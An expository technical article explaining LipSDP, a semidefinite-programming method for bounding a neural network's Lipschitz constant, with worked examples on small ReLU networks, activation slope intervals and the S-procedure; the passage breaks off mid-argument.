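# LipSDP: bounding a neural network's Lipschitz constant with a semidefinite program

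## What is being computed and what it is compared with

LipSDP computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a trained neural network from the network's weights. The Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania introduced the method in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). SDP stands for semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that constrains the eigenvalues of a matrix. The bound is compared with the true constant, which is usually unknown, and with the product of the weight matrices' norms, a bound that takes much less computation.

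### The Lipschitz constant of a network

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. The bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. For a function of one variable the constant is the steepest slope of the graph, counted without its sign. With more variables the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, takes the place of the slope, and the constant is the largest factor by which the Jacobian at any point lengthens a vector. Kinks in the graph do no harm, because a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere, a theorem of Rademacher on which Scaman and Virmaux (2018) rely in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*.

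LipSDP applies to feed-forward networks, in which data pass through a fixed sequence of layers and never return to an earlier one. A network with l hidden layers has weight matrices W₀, …, Wₗ and bias vectors b₀, …, bₗ, and it computes

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖxₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, l − 1,  f(x) = Wₗxₗ + bₗ.

The activation φ applies the same scalar function to every entry of its argument. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of x₁, …, xₗ is a hidden neuron. The network has l + 1 weight matrices but only l activation steps, because the output layer has no activation.

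The following network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Here W₀ is the column (2, 1), b₀ is (0, −1), W₁ is the row (1, −1) and b₁ is 0. The graph has three straight pieces.

| Input | Neurons with positive input | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | ReLU(2x) | 2x | 2 |
| x > 1 | ReLU(2x) and ReLU(x − 1) | x + 1 | 1 |

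So the Lipschitz constant is 2, and the pair of inputs 0 and 1 attains it, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 2.

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L can be used to prove guarantees about a network. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that if a classifier scores its chosen class at least m above every other class, no input change shorter than m/(√2·L) can alter the decision. When a network controls a machine, L limits the gain the network contributes to the feedback loop, which an engineer can use in showing that the loop is stable. Both arguments still hold with an upper bound in place of L, but the guarantees are more conservative.

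These guarantees can be false if they rely on a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose someone measures the slope of the small network at a thousand inputs, all of them above 1. Every measurement gives 1, and the resulting guarantee covers input changes twice as large as it should. Fazlyab and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that estimates the constant from randomly sampled gradients.

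With one input and two neurons, it is easy to read off the slope of the steepest piece. But Scaman and Virmaux showed that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that the problem is still NP-hard when the network is convex and all its output weights equal one. It is still feasible to compute a bound for networks of any size.

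### The naive product bound

The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. It equals the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has spectral norm 3, because it triples the vector (1, 0) and stretches no vector by more. The norm cannot always be read directly from the entries. If W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then WᵀW has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its larger eigenvalue is about 2.618, so the spectral norm of W is about 1.618. The map x ↦ Wx + b has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖, since the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

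A bound for the whole network follows layer by layer. Take two inputs x and y, and let xₖ and yₖ be the values they produce at layer k. For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) are never further apart than a and b, and the same holds for tanh and most other activations. Applied entry by entry, this gives

‖xₖ₊₁ − yₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖ ‖xₖ − yₖ‖.

Using this for each hidden layer in turn, and then multiplying by the norm of the output matrix, yields

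‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖Wₗ‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₀‖ ‖x − y‖.

The product of the spectral norms is called the naive product bound. Szegedy and colleagues described it in 2013, and Scaman and Virmaux know of no earlier upper bound for neural networks. It follows from a general rule that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The same rule gives a sharper bound for some activations, such as the sigmoid, whose constant is 1/4. Each sigmoid layer therefore contributes a further factor of 1/4. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work wrongly gave the sigmoid's constant as 1.

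For the small network, ‖W₀‖ = √5 and ‖W₁‖ = √2, so the naive bound is √10 ≈ 3.16. It exceeds the true constant by 58 per cent.

The product bound can exceed the true constant partly because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, let A = (3 0; 0 1) feed into B = (1 0; 0 3), with no activation between them. Each matrix has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But A triples only the first coordinate and B triples only the second, so BA = (3 0; 0 3) and the true constant is 3.

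Activations add to the excess because they shrink differences unevenly. A ReLU neuron preserves the difference between two inputs when both are positive, removes it when both are negative, and shrinks it when their signs differ. In the small network, the slope at any input other than 0 and 1 is W₁DW₀ = 2d₁ − d₂, where D is a diagonal matrix whose entries d₁ and d₂ are 1 for a neuron with positive input and 0 otherwise. A slope of √10 would require D to turn the vector (2, 1) into one of the same length pointing along (1, −1), which no diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 can do. The largest slope D allows is 2, when d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.

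Scaman and Virmaux showed that, in general, the product bound is exact only if every activation layer maps the direction in which one weight matrix's output is stretched most onto the direction that the next matrix stretches most. An activation layer acts as a diagonal matrix of slopes, which has limited ability to turn one vector into another. If the two directions are independent and random in a high-dimensional space, and each weight matrix has one singular value far above the rest, then even the best choice of slopes preserves only a fraction 1/π of the stretch at each activation layer. With five weight matrices, and so four activation layers, the product bound would be about a hundred times too large. Scaman and Virmaux present this as the best improvement one could hope for, because trained weights are not random and their smaller singular values are seldom negligible.

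Fazlyab and colleagues also compare their bound with the norm of the product of the weights, ‖Wₗ ⋯ W₁W₀‖, which they call the naive lower bound. For the small network it is |2 − 1| = 1. Despite its name, this norm can exceed the Lipschitz constant. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is just x, with constant 1, but its weights (1, −1) and (1, −1) multiply to 2. The norm is the gain of the network when every activation has slope 1 at once, and a ReLU network may have no input for which that happens. An upper bound close to this norm is therefore known to be tight only if such an input exists.

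### Matrix inequalities and semidefinite programs

A method has to treat the layers together to get below the product bound. LipSDP does this with a single condition on one symmetric matrix.

A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite, written P ⪰ 0, when zᵀPz ≥ 0 for every vector z, or equivalently when P has no negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix (2 1; 1 2) is positive semidefinite because its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. A matrix with only positive entries can fail to be positive semidefinite. The matrix (1 2; 2 1) fails because its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, and the vector z = (1, −1) gives zᵀPz = −2. A two-by-two matrix (a b; b c) is positive semidefinite exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b². The notation P ⪯ 0 means that −P is positive semidefinite, so P has no positive eigenvalue.

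A matrix inequality is the condition M ⪯ 0 for a symmetric matrix M whose entries depend linearly on some unknown numbers, apart from constants. (Many authors, among them Vandenberghe and Boyd (1996), in *Semidefinite Programming*, put the inequality the other way round, which amounts to a change of sign.) The Lipschitz constant of the linear map x ↦ Ax gives a simple case. The requirement ‖Ax‖² ≤ ρ‖x‖² for all x is the same as AᵀA − ρI ⪯ 0, where I is the identity matrix. For A = (3 0; 0 1) the matrix is

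(9 − ρ  0; 0  1 − ρ),

and it has no positive eigenvalue exactly when ρ ≥ 9.

A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to a matrix inequality. Minimising ρ in the case just given is a semidefinite program with solution ρ = 9, whose square root is the spectral norm, 3. LipSDP also minimises ρ, and its bound on the Lipschitz constant is √ρ.

Such programs are tractable because they are convex. If two sets of values for the unknowns satisfy a matrix inequality, so does every weighted average of them, and a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Vandenberghe and Boyd survey interior-point methods, which solve semidefinite programs to a given accuracy in time polynomial in the program's size.

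The remaining tool, the Schur complement, turns a condition containing a quotient into a matrix inequality, or back again. If c > 0, then (a b; b c) is positive semidefinite exactly when a − b²/c, the Schur complement of c, is at least 0. For instance, (a 2; 2 1) is positive semidefinite exactly when a ≥ 4. The rule carries over to block matrices (A B; Bᵀ C), with Schur complement A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ, if C is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are strictly positive, as set out in the lecture notes *Semidefinite Optimization*.

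A program with two unknowns, ρ and t, shows the tool at work:

minimise ρ subject to (−ρ  t; t  1 − 2t) ⪯ 0.

Changing the sign gives (ρ  −t; −t  2t − 1) ⪰ 0. The lower right entry cannot be negative, and it cannot be zero either, because t would then be 1/2 and the test ac ≥ b² would fail. So 2t − 1 > 0, and the Schur complement turns the constraint into

ρ ≥ t²/(2t − 1).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 1, where it equals 1. This minimization is the program that LipSDP solves for a single ReLU neuron with both weights equal to one, f(x) = ReLU(x), and the bound √1 = 1 is the true Lipschitz constant. The unknown t is a multiplier that weights the information the method uses about the neuron. With t = 2, the smallest permitted ρ is 4/3 and the bound is about 1.15, which is looser but still correct. Every admissible t gives a valid bound, and the solver finds the smallest.

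### Origin of the method

Control theorists were using these methods long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, by Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993), already included a brief history of matrix inequalities in the field. A standard technique is to replace a nonlinear component with a quadratic inequality that its inputs and outputs always satisfy, then prove the desired result from the inequality alone. LipSDP uses incremental quadratic constraints, which are inequalities on the differences in a function's inputs and outputs between two points. Fazlyab and colleagues take these from work by Açıkmeşe and Corless (2011) on observers, which reconstruct a system's internal state from measurements. Fazlyab had already used related constraints with other co-authors to analyse optimisation algorithms, and early in 2019, with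 Morari and Pappas, to verify the behaviour of neural networks on a given set of inputs. The LipSDP paper of the same year extended the approach to all inputs at once. It uses the fact that the Lipschitz condition, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ ρ‖x − y‖², is itself an incremental quadratic constraint on the whole network, so the known facts about the activations and the claim to be proved have the same mathematical form.

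## Describing an activation function by a quadratic inequality

The activations are the only nonlinear part of the network. LipSDP replaces each one with a quadratic inequality that depends only on how steep the function's graph can be.

### From chord slopes to one inequality

A chord is the straight line between two points of a graph. A scalar function φ is slope-restricted on [α, β] if every chord of its graph has a slope between α and β:

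α ≤ (φ(y) − φ(x)) / (y − x) ≤ β for all x ≠ y.

The chord of ReLU from x = −1 to y = 2 rises by 2 over a distance of 3, so its slope is 2/3. No chord of ReLU has a slope below 0 or above 1, so ReLU is slope-restricted on [0, 1]. The condition uses chords rather than derivatives because the Lipschitz condition compares two inputs that may be far apart. The derivative is still the easiest way to find the interval. By the mean value theorem, every chord slope of a smooth function lies between its smallest and largest derivatives, and the slopes of short chords get arbitrarily close to both.

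Write Δ for y − x and Δφ for φ(y) − φ(x), so that the slope is s = Δφ/Δ. A number s lies between α and β exactly when s − α and s − β do not share a sign, that is, when

(s − α)(s − β) ≤ 0.

Multiplying by Δ², which is positive, removes the division:

(Δφ − αΔ)(Δφ − βΔ) ≤ 0.

This also holds when Δ = 0, since Δφ is then 0 too. Multiplying out, changing the sign and doubling gives

−2αβ Δ² + 2(α + β) Δ Δφ − 2 Δφ² ≥ 0,

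which in matrix form is

(Δ, Δφ) (−2αβ  α + β; α + β  −2) (Δ, Δφ)ᵀ ≥ 0.

The doubling is only there to avoid fractions. Every step is reversible, so the quadratic inequality holds for all pairs x and y if and only if φ is slope-restricted on [α, β].

For ReLU, α = 0 and β = 1, so the left-hand side is 2Δφ(Δ − Δφ).

| x | y | Δ | Δφ | Slope | 2Δφ(Δ − Δφ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 4 |
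| 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 2/3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expression is zero when the slope is at either end of the interval and positive when it is inside. It is negative for changes that ReLU cannot produce. For an input change of 3, an output change of 4 gives 2 · 4 · (3 − 4) = −8, and an output change of −1 also gives −8. In the plane with axes Δ and Δφ, the permitted points fill the double wedge between the lines of slope α and β. The matrix must have a negative eigenvalue, because a positive semidefinite matrix would make the inequality true for every pair of numbers and so would not constrain φ. Here the determinant is 4αβ − (α + β)² = −(β − α)², so whenever α < β one eigenvalue is negative and the other positive.

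### Why the inequality is called incremental

"Incremental" refers to the differences Δ and Δφ. An older, weaker kind of constraint uses x and φ(x) in their place, so it limits only the slopes of chords that pass through the origin.

A step function shows how much weaker the constraint measured from zero is than the incremental one. Let φ(x) be 0 for x < 1 and 1 for x ≥ 1. The ratio φ(x)/x always lies in [0, 1], so φ satisfies the constraint measured from zero. But between x = 0.99 and x = 1 the output rises by 1 while the input rises by 0.01, a slope of 100. The slope grows without bound as the left point approaches 1, so φ has no Lipschitz constant. The points 0.99 and 1 violate the incremental inequality, because 2 · 1 · (0.01 − 1) = −1.98 is negative.

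An inequality that measures inputs and outputs from zero can also fail for an increasing function that is never steep, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sigmoid is 1/2 at zero and about 0.27 at −1. Putting x = −1 and φ(x) = 0.27 into the ReLU expression gives about −0.68, which violates the inequality. Using the difference between two outputs instead cancels the offset of 1/2.

Fazlyab and colleagues connect the constraint measured from zero to the incremental constraint by moving the origin. For any fixed input z, the function δ ↦ φ(z + δ) − φ(z) passes through zero, and its chords have the same slopes as those of φ. Applying the constraint measured from zero to this function gives the incremental constraint for φ.

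In the general definition, a function φ satisfies the incremental quadratic constraint defined by a symmetric matrix Q if (x − y, φ(x) − φ(y)) Q (x − y, φ(x) − φ(y))ᵀ ≥ 0 for all vectors x and y. This allows functions of several variables, such as softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities that each depend on every score. Softmax is the gradient of a convex function, and Fazlyab and colleagues use this to show that it obeys the inequality above with α = 0 and β = 1, provided all its entries carry the same weight. Luo and colleagues found that its exact Lipschitz constant is 1/2, so β = 1/2 also works.

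### One weight per neuron

A layer contains many neurons, each with its own inequality. Suppose there are n of them, and let Δᵢ and Δφᵢ be the changes in the input and output of neuron i. Multiply the inequality of neuron i by a number λᵢ ≥ 0 and add up:

Σᵢ λᵢ (−2αβ Δᵢ² + 2(α + β) Δᵢ Δφᵢ − 2 Δφᵢ²) ≥ 0.

The weights λᵢ are the multipliers. Placing them on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix T, and writing Δ and Δφ for the vectors of all the changes, turns the sum into

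(Δ, Δφ) (−2αβT  (α + β)T; (α + β)T  −2T) (Δ, Δφ)ᵀ ≥ 0.

The two-by-two matrix is now a matrix of four blocks, each a multiple of T. For α = 0 and β = 1 it is (0 T; T −2T), the form that *LipKernel* (2024) uses for convolutional networks. In the one-neuron program for f(x) = ReLU(x), T had a single entry, the unknown t, which appeared as t off the diagonal and −2t in the lower right corner. For a network with several hidden layers, the same formula covers all of them together, and n is the total number of hidden neurons.

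The multipliers must be nonnegative, because a negative one reverses its neuron's inequality and can make the weighted sum negative. For example, suppose the input of one ReLU neuron goes from −1 to 2 and the input of another goes from 1 to −1. The first contributes 2 · 2 · (3 − 2) = 4 and the second 2 · (−1) · (−2 + 1) = 2. With multipliers 1 and 3 the sum is 10, but with 1 and −3 it is −2.

A single weighted sum is weaker than the n inequalities it combines, since a large positive term can hide a violation elsewhere. Together, the sums for all choices of nonnegative weights are equivalent to the n inequalities, because setting all weights but one to zero recovers each neuron's own inequality. The semidefinite program searches for the weights that give the smallest bound. Fazlyab and colleagues also allowed weights on pairs of neurons, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz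 bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) refuted this extension with a counterexample that doesn't affect the diagonal version, which uses one weight per neuron.

### Slope intervals of common activations

The network's designer has already chosen the activation, which determines α and β, so the user must supply their correct values as inputs to the program. In the table, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and γ is a fixed parameter of the activation.

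| Activation | Formula | Smallest interval [α, β] |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | [0, 1] |
| tanh | tanh(x) | [0, 1] |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | [0, 1] |
| ELU, 0 < γ ≤ 1 | x if x > 0, otherwise γ(eˣ − 1) | [0, 1] |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | [0, 1/4] |
| Leaky ReLU, 0 < γ < 1 | max(γx, x) | [γ, 1] |
| GELU | xΦ(x) | [−0.129, 1.129] |
| SiLU, also called Swish | x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | [−0.1, 1.1] |

The last two rows are rounded outwards, so that the true interval lies inside the printed one.

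A table of Lipschitz constants, such as the one from Luo and colleagues, gives only the largest absolute value of each function's slope. That determines β for every function here, but not α. For GELU, α follows from a symmetry in the proof by Luo and colleagues, g(−x) = 1 − g(x), where g(x) is the slope at x. The slope is largest at x = √2, where it is about 1.1289, so it is smallest at x = −√2, where it is about −0.1289. SiLU has the same symmetry, with its extremes near x = 2.4 and x = −2.4.

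GELU and SiLU are not monotone, so their slopes are negative for some inputs. GELU falls from just under 0 to about −0.17 as x rises to −0.75, then increases. The 2019 definition of slope restriction requires α ≥ 0, which excludes such functions. GELU, which dates from 2016, is therefore a counterexample to Fazlyab and colleagues' statement that every activation used in deep learning satisfies the definition.

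The inequality also holds when α is negative. Its derivation uses only that s lies between α and β, where (s − α)(s − β) is at most zero whatever the signs of α and β. For example, between x = −2 and x = −1, GELU changes from about −0.046 to about −0.159, a slope of −0.113. With the interval [−0.129, 1.129], the product is (−0.113 + 0.129)(−0.113 − 1.129) ≈ −0.02, so the inequality holds. With [0, 1], it is (−0.113)(−1.113) ≈ 0.13, so the inequality fails. The condition α ≥ 0 comes from treating the activation as the gradient of a convex function, because such a gradient cannot decrease. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, state the same block matrix with diagonal multipliers for any finite interval, including those with a negative lower end.

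Some activations have no slope interval because they are not scalar functions of one neuron's input. MaxMin, for example, acts on groups of neurons. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) uses other quadratic inequalities for MaxMin and other activations of this kind.

### Intervals that are too wide or too narrow

An interval wider than necessary still gives a true inequality, because it contains every slope in the smaller interval. The bound stays valid but can become looser. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, prove that narrowing any neuron's interval never increases the LipSDP bound, as long as the interval remains correct.

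The sigmoid is the most common case of an activation function being given too wide an interval. Its slope lies in [0, 1/4], but the 2019 paper and the page for the code that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) released with it both give [0, 1]. For an interval [0, β] the inequality is Δφ(βΔ − Δφ) ≥ 0, where Δφ is the change in the neuron's output and Δ is the change in its input, which is proportional to the weights feeding it. Using β = 1 instead of β = 1/4 therefore has the same effect as multiplying those weights by four. The LipSDP bound is proportional to each weight matrix, so for a network with l hidden layers it is 4ˡ times larger than it needs to be, or 64 times larger for three hidden layers. The naive product bound, with a factor of 1/4 for each sigmoid layer, may well be smaller than that LipSDP bound, and it takes far less computation. The code's --alpha and --beta options set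 the interval, and setting --beta to 0.25 corrects it for a sigmoid network.

A wide interval can also discard the sign of the slope. If we know only that an activation has Lipschitz constant 1, the interval is [−1, 1] and the inequality reduces to Δφ² ≤ Δ², which is all that the naive product bound uses about the activation. Setting the lower end to α = 0 adds the fact that the activation never decreases, which can tighten the bound. For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 2d₁ − d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the neuron slopes. This is at most 2 when both lie in [0, 1], but it can reach 3 when they may lie anywhere in [−1, 1], with d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −1. Gokhale and colleagues report the same effect in recurrent networks, where they can prove stability for a larger set of weight matrices when they use the fact that the activation is nondecreasing.

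An interval that is too narrow is a much more serious mistake, because the inequality is then false for some pairs of inputs and the method can return a number below the true constant. For example, the network f(x) = GELU(x) has Lipschitz constant 1.129, but LipSDP gives 1 with the interval [0, 1].

Correcting only the upper end does not help in general. Consider

f(x) = GELU(x + √2) − GELU(x − √2).

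At x = 0 the first neuron has its largest slope, 1.129, and the second its smallest, −0.129, so the slope of f is about 1.258. A user who takes β = 1.129 from a table of Lipschitz constants and leaves α at 0 gets a bound of 1.129, the largest difference between two slopes in [0, 1.129]. This is too small, but the solver reports no error because it has correctly solved the program with α = 0.

Checking that the quadratic expression is zero at both (Δ, Δφ) = (1, α) and (1, β) catches many such mistakes. Many papers write the inequality as pΔ² − 2mΔΔφ + Δφ² ≤ 0, with p = αβ and m = (α + β)/2. The check is most useful for this form because α and β no longer appear separately. For the leaky ReLU, Xu and Sivaranjani print p = (γ + 1)/2 and m = (1 + γ²)/2, but the definitions give p = γ and m = (1 + γ)/2. For γ = 0.01 and Δφ = Δ = 1, the printed values give about 0.505 instead of 0. With these values,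 no chord satisfies the inequality.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality does not depend on the range of inputs a neuron receives. A tanh neuron has a slope close to 1 if its input stays near 0 and close to 0 if its input stays near 5, but LipSDP uses the slope interval [0, 1] in both cases. The inequality depends only on this interval, not on the shape of the activation function, so LipSDP returns the same bound for a tanh network as for a ReLU network with the same weights.

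The biases cancel in the differences, although they help to determine where on its curve a neuron operates. Changing one bias in the small network shows the consequence. The function

f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 1)

has the same weights as before, with bias 1 in place of −1 in the second neuron. Its slope is 0 below −1, then −1 up to 0, and 1 from there on, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, half that of the original. The slope 2 would require the first neuron to be active and the second inactive. That never happens here, since the first is active only for x > 0 and the second is active for every x > −1. Any method that uses only the weights and the interval [0, 1] must return at least 2 for both networks, because 2 is the true constant of one of them.

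Xu and Sivaranjani recover part of this information by giving each neuron its own slope interval. The weighted sum stays the same except that αᵢ and βᵢ replace α and β in the term for neuron i. To find them, they consider only network inputs within a ball around a chosen point, calculate a range [a, b] that must contain the neuron's input, and take the smallest and largest slope of the activation over that range. For tanh and the range [1, 2], the interval shrinks from [0, 1] to about [0.07, 0.42]. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 if its range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative.

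The paper's closed formula for tanh, however, is correct only if the range does not contain zero, because it takes the largest slope from whichever end of the range is nearer to zero. For [−1, 2] it gives 0.42, although tanh has slope 1 at zero, so the resulting slope interval is too narrow. Taking the maximum slope over the whole range avoids the error. A bound obtained from slope intervals over limited ranges holds only for pairs of inputs inside the ball, whereas the interval for the whole curve gives a bound for every pair.

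## Building the matrix inequality and proving that it gives a bound

The weighted sum of the neurons' inequalities limits how a layer's outputs can change when its inputs change. LipSDP combines this sum with the weight matrices and the Lipschitz condition in one symmetric matrix, M(ρ, T). If M(ρ, T) has no positive eigenvalue, √ρ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

### One hidden layer

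Let f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁ be a network whose activation φ is slope-restricted on [α, β]. For two inputs x and y, let δ₀ = y − x be the change in the network's input, and let δ₁ be the resulting change in the outputs of the hidden neurons. The biases cancel, so the inputs of the hidden neurons change by W₀δ₀ and the network's output changes by W₁δ₁.

With W₀δ₀ as the change in the neurons' inputs and δ₁ as the change in their outputs, the weighted sum becomes

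S = −2αβ (W₀δ₀)ᵀT(W₀δ₀) + 2(α + β)(W₀δ₀)ᵀTδ₁ − 2δ₁ᵀTδ₁ ≥ 0,

where T is diagonal and holds one nonnegative multiplier per neuron. The Lipschitz condition to be proved is

‖W₁δ₁‖² − ρ‖δ₀‖² ≤ 0.

Adding the two left-hand sides gives a quadratic form in the vector z = (δ₀, δ₁). Its matrix is M(ρ, T):

| | δ₀ | δ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **δ₀** | −2αβW₀ᵀTW₀ − ρI | (α + β)W₀ᵀT |
| **δ₁** | (α + β)TW₀ | −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ |

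The theorem is that if M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0 for some diagonal T with nonnegative entries, then ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ √ρ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y. The proof has four steps.

1. Choose any inputs x and y and form z = (δ₀, δ₁). Because M ⪯ 0, zᵀMz ≤ 0.
2. Multiply out the blocks: zᵀMz = S + ‖W₁δ₁‖² − ρ‖δ₀‖².
3. The activation guarantees S ≥ 0, so leaving S out cannot increase the right-hand side. Hence ‖W₁δ₁‖² − ρ‖δ₀‖² ≤ zᵀMz ≤ 0.
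4. Since W₁δ₁ = f(y) − f(x), this gives ‖f(y) − f(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖y − x‖². Take square roots.

This is Theorem 1 of Fazlyab and colleagues, restricted to diagonal T as Pauli and colleagues restated it. The proof uses the form of T only in step 3, which can fail when T contains weights on pairs of neurons. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still refers readers to the 2019 lemma for the set of admissible T, which includes non-diagonal matrices. Anyone who builds the program from that lemma should keep only the diagonal ones. The 2019 proof also has a few misprints, including missing transposes on W₀ and a missing square on ‖x − y‖, but they do not affect the argument.

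### A certificate checked by hand

The network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) has W₀ = (2, 1) as a column and W₁ = (1, −1) as a row. Its slope interval is [0, 1], so the terms with αβ vanish. Take T = diag(1, 2) and ρ = 4. Then TW₀ = (2, 2), and

−2T + W₁ᵀW₁ = (−2 0; 0 −4) + (1 −1; −1 1) = (−1 −1; −1 −3).

Assembling the blocks and changing the sign gives

−M = (4 −2 −2; −2 1 1; −2 1 3).

Let a be the change in the input and let b and c be the changes in the outputs of the two neurons. The quadratic form of −M is

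4a² + b² + 3c² − 4ab − 4ac + 2bc = (2a − b − c)² + 2c².

A sum of squares is never negative, so M ⪯ 0 and the Lipschitz constant is at most √4 = 2.

Written out in full, the certificate is an identity that anyone can verify by expanding both sides:

4a² − (b − c)² = 2b(2a − b) + 2 · 2c(a − c) + (2a − b − c)² + 2c².

The left-hand side is ρ times the squared input change minus the squared output change. The first two terms on the right come from the neurons' inequalities, with multipliers 1 and 2, and are nonnegative for ReLU. The remaining terms are squares. For the inputs 0 and 3, the changes are a = 3, b = 6 and c = 2, so the left-hand side is 36 − 16 = 20 and the right-hand side is 0 + 8 + 4 + 8 = 20.

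The check does not depend on how T and ρ were found. On its own, it shows only that the Lipschitz constant is at most 2 and does not rule out a smaller ρ with another T. However, this network's slope between the inputs 0 and 1 is 2, so no smaller bound could be correct.

But the check can fail even when the bound is true. With T = diag(1, 1), the vector (a, 1, −1) gives zᵀMz = 2a − ρa², which is positive for every a between 0 and 2/ρ. So this T fails for every ρ, even though the network has a finite Lipschitz constant.

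The gain over the naive product bound can be larger. Put ReLU between the matrices W₀ = (3 0; 0 1) and W₁ = (1 0; 0 3), whose product bound is 9. With T = diag(1, 9) and ρ = 9, the quadratic form of −M is

(3a₁ − b₁)² + 9(a₂ − b₂)²,

where a₁ and a₂ are the changes in the two inputs, and b₁ and b₂ are the changes in the neurons' outputs. This proves a bound of 3, which is the true constant.

### The S-procedure

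Control theorists call this way of deriving one quadratic inequality from others the S-procedure. Stanford's *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009), a set of lecture slides, states the general form. Suppose F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ are symmetric matrices, and the goal is to show that zᵀF₀z ≥ 0 for every z that satisfies all the inequalities zᵀFᵢz ≥ 0. It is enough to find numbers τᵢ ≥ 0 such that

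F₀ ⪰ τ₁F₁ + … + τₖFₖ.

Suppose there are numbers τᵢ ≥ 0 that make F₀ − (τ₁F₁ + … + τₙFₙ) positive semidefinite. Then zᵀF₀z ≥ τ₁zᵀF₁z + … + τₙzᵀFₙz, so zᵀF₀z is nonnegative whenever every zᵀFᵢz is. In LipSDP, zᵀF₀z is ρ‖δ₀‖² − ‖W₁δ₁‖², and each inequality zᵀFᵢz ≥ 0 comes from one neuron. The numbers τᵢ are the multipliers λᵢ on the diagonal of T, and M = λ₁F₁ + … + λₙFₙ − F₀.

A pair (ρ, T) is a feasible point of the program if M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0 and the multipliers are nonnegative. Every feasible point gives a valid bound, because the four steps above do not require optimality. If a solver stops early at a feasible point, the bound is larger than necessary but still valid. Infeasible points, such as those that violate the inequality slightly because of rounding, lack this guarantee.

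The smallest feasible ρ can still exceed the square of the true constant. One reason is that the inequalities ignore the biases, as with ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 1). The S-procedure can loosen the bound further. According to the Stanford slides, it is exact when there is a single inequality F₁ and some vector u has uᵀF₁u > 0. With several inequalities, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. LipSDP has one inequality per hidden neuron, so the exactness result applies only when the network has one hidden neuron.

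A network with three neurons shows the loss from the S-procedure alone. Let

f(x) = v₁ReLU(x) + v₂ReLU(x − 1) + v₃ReLU(x − 2),

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are vectors of length 1 in the plane, at angles of 120° to one another. The three vectors add up to zero, and any two of them add up to a vector of length 1. The slope of f is therefore v₁ between 0 and 1, v₁ + v₂ between 1 and 2, and 0 above 2, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Allowing each neuron any slope between 0 and 1, independently of the others, does not raise it. The length of d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + d₃v₃ is a convex function of the slopes, so it is largest when every slope is 0 or 1, and then it is at most 1.

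The slope intervals thus suffice for a bound of 1, but no diagonal T proves it. If M ⪯ 0, then zᵀMz ≤ 0 for all vectors z, including those that no pair of inputs can produce. In one such vector, the network's input doesn't change and the neurons' outputs change by (1, −1, 0). For this z, the inequality becomes −2(λ₁ + λ₂) + 3 ≤ 0, since ‖v₁ − v₂‖² = 3. So λ₁ + λ₂ ≥ 3/2, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Adding the three conditions gives λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ ≥ 9/4.

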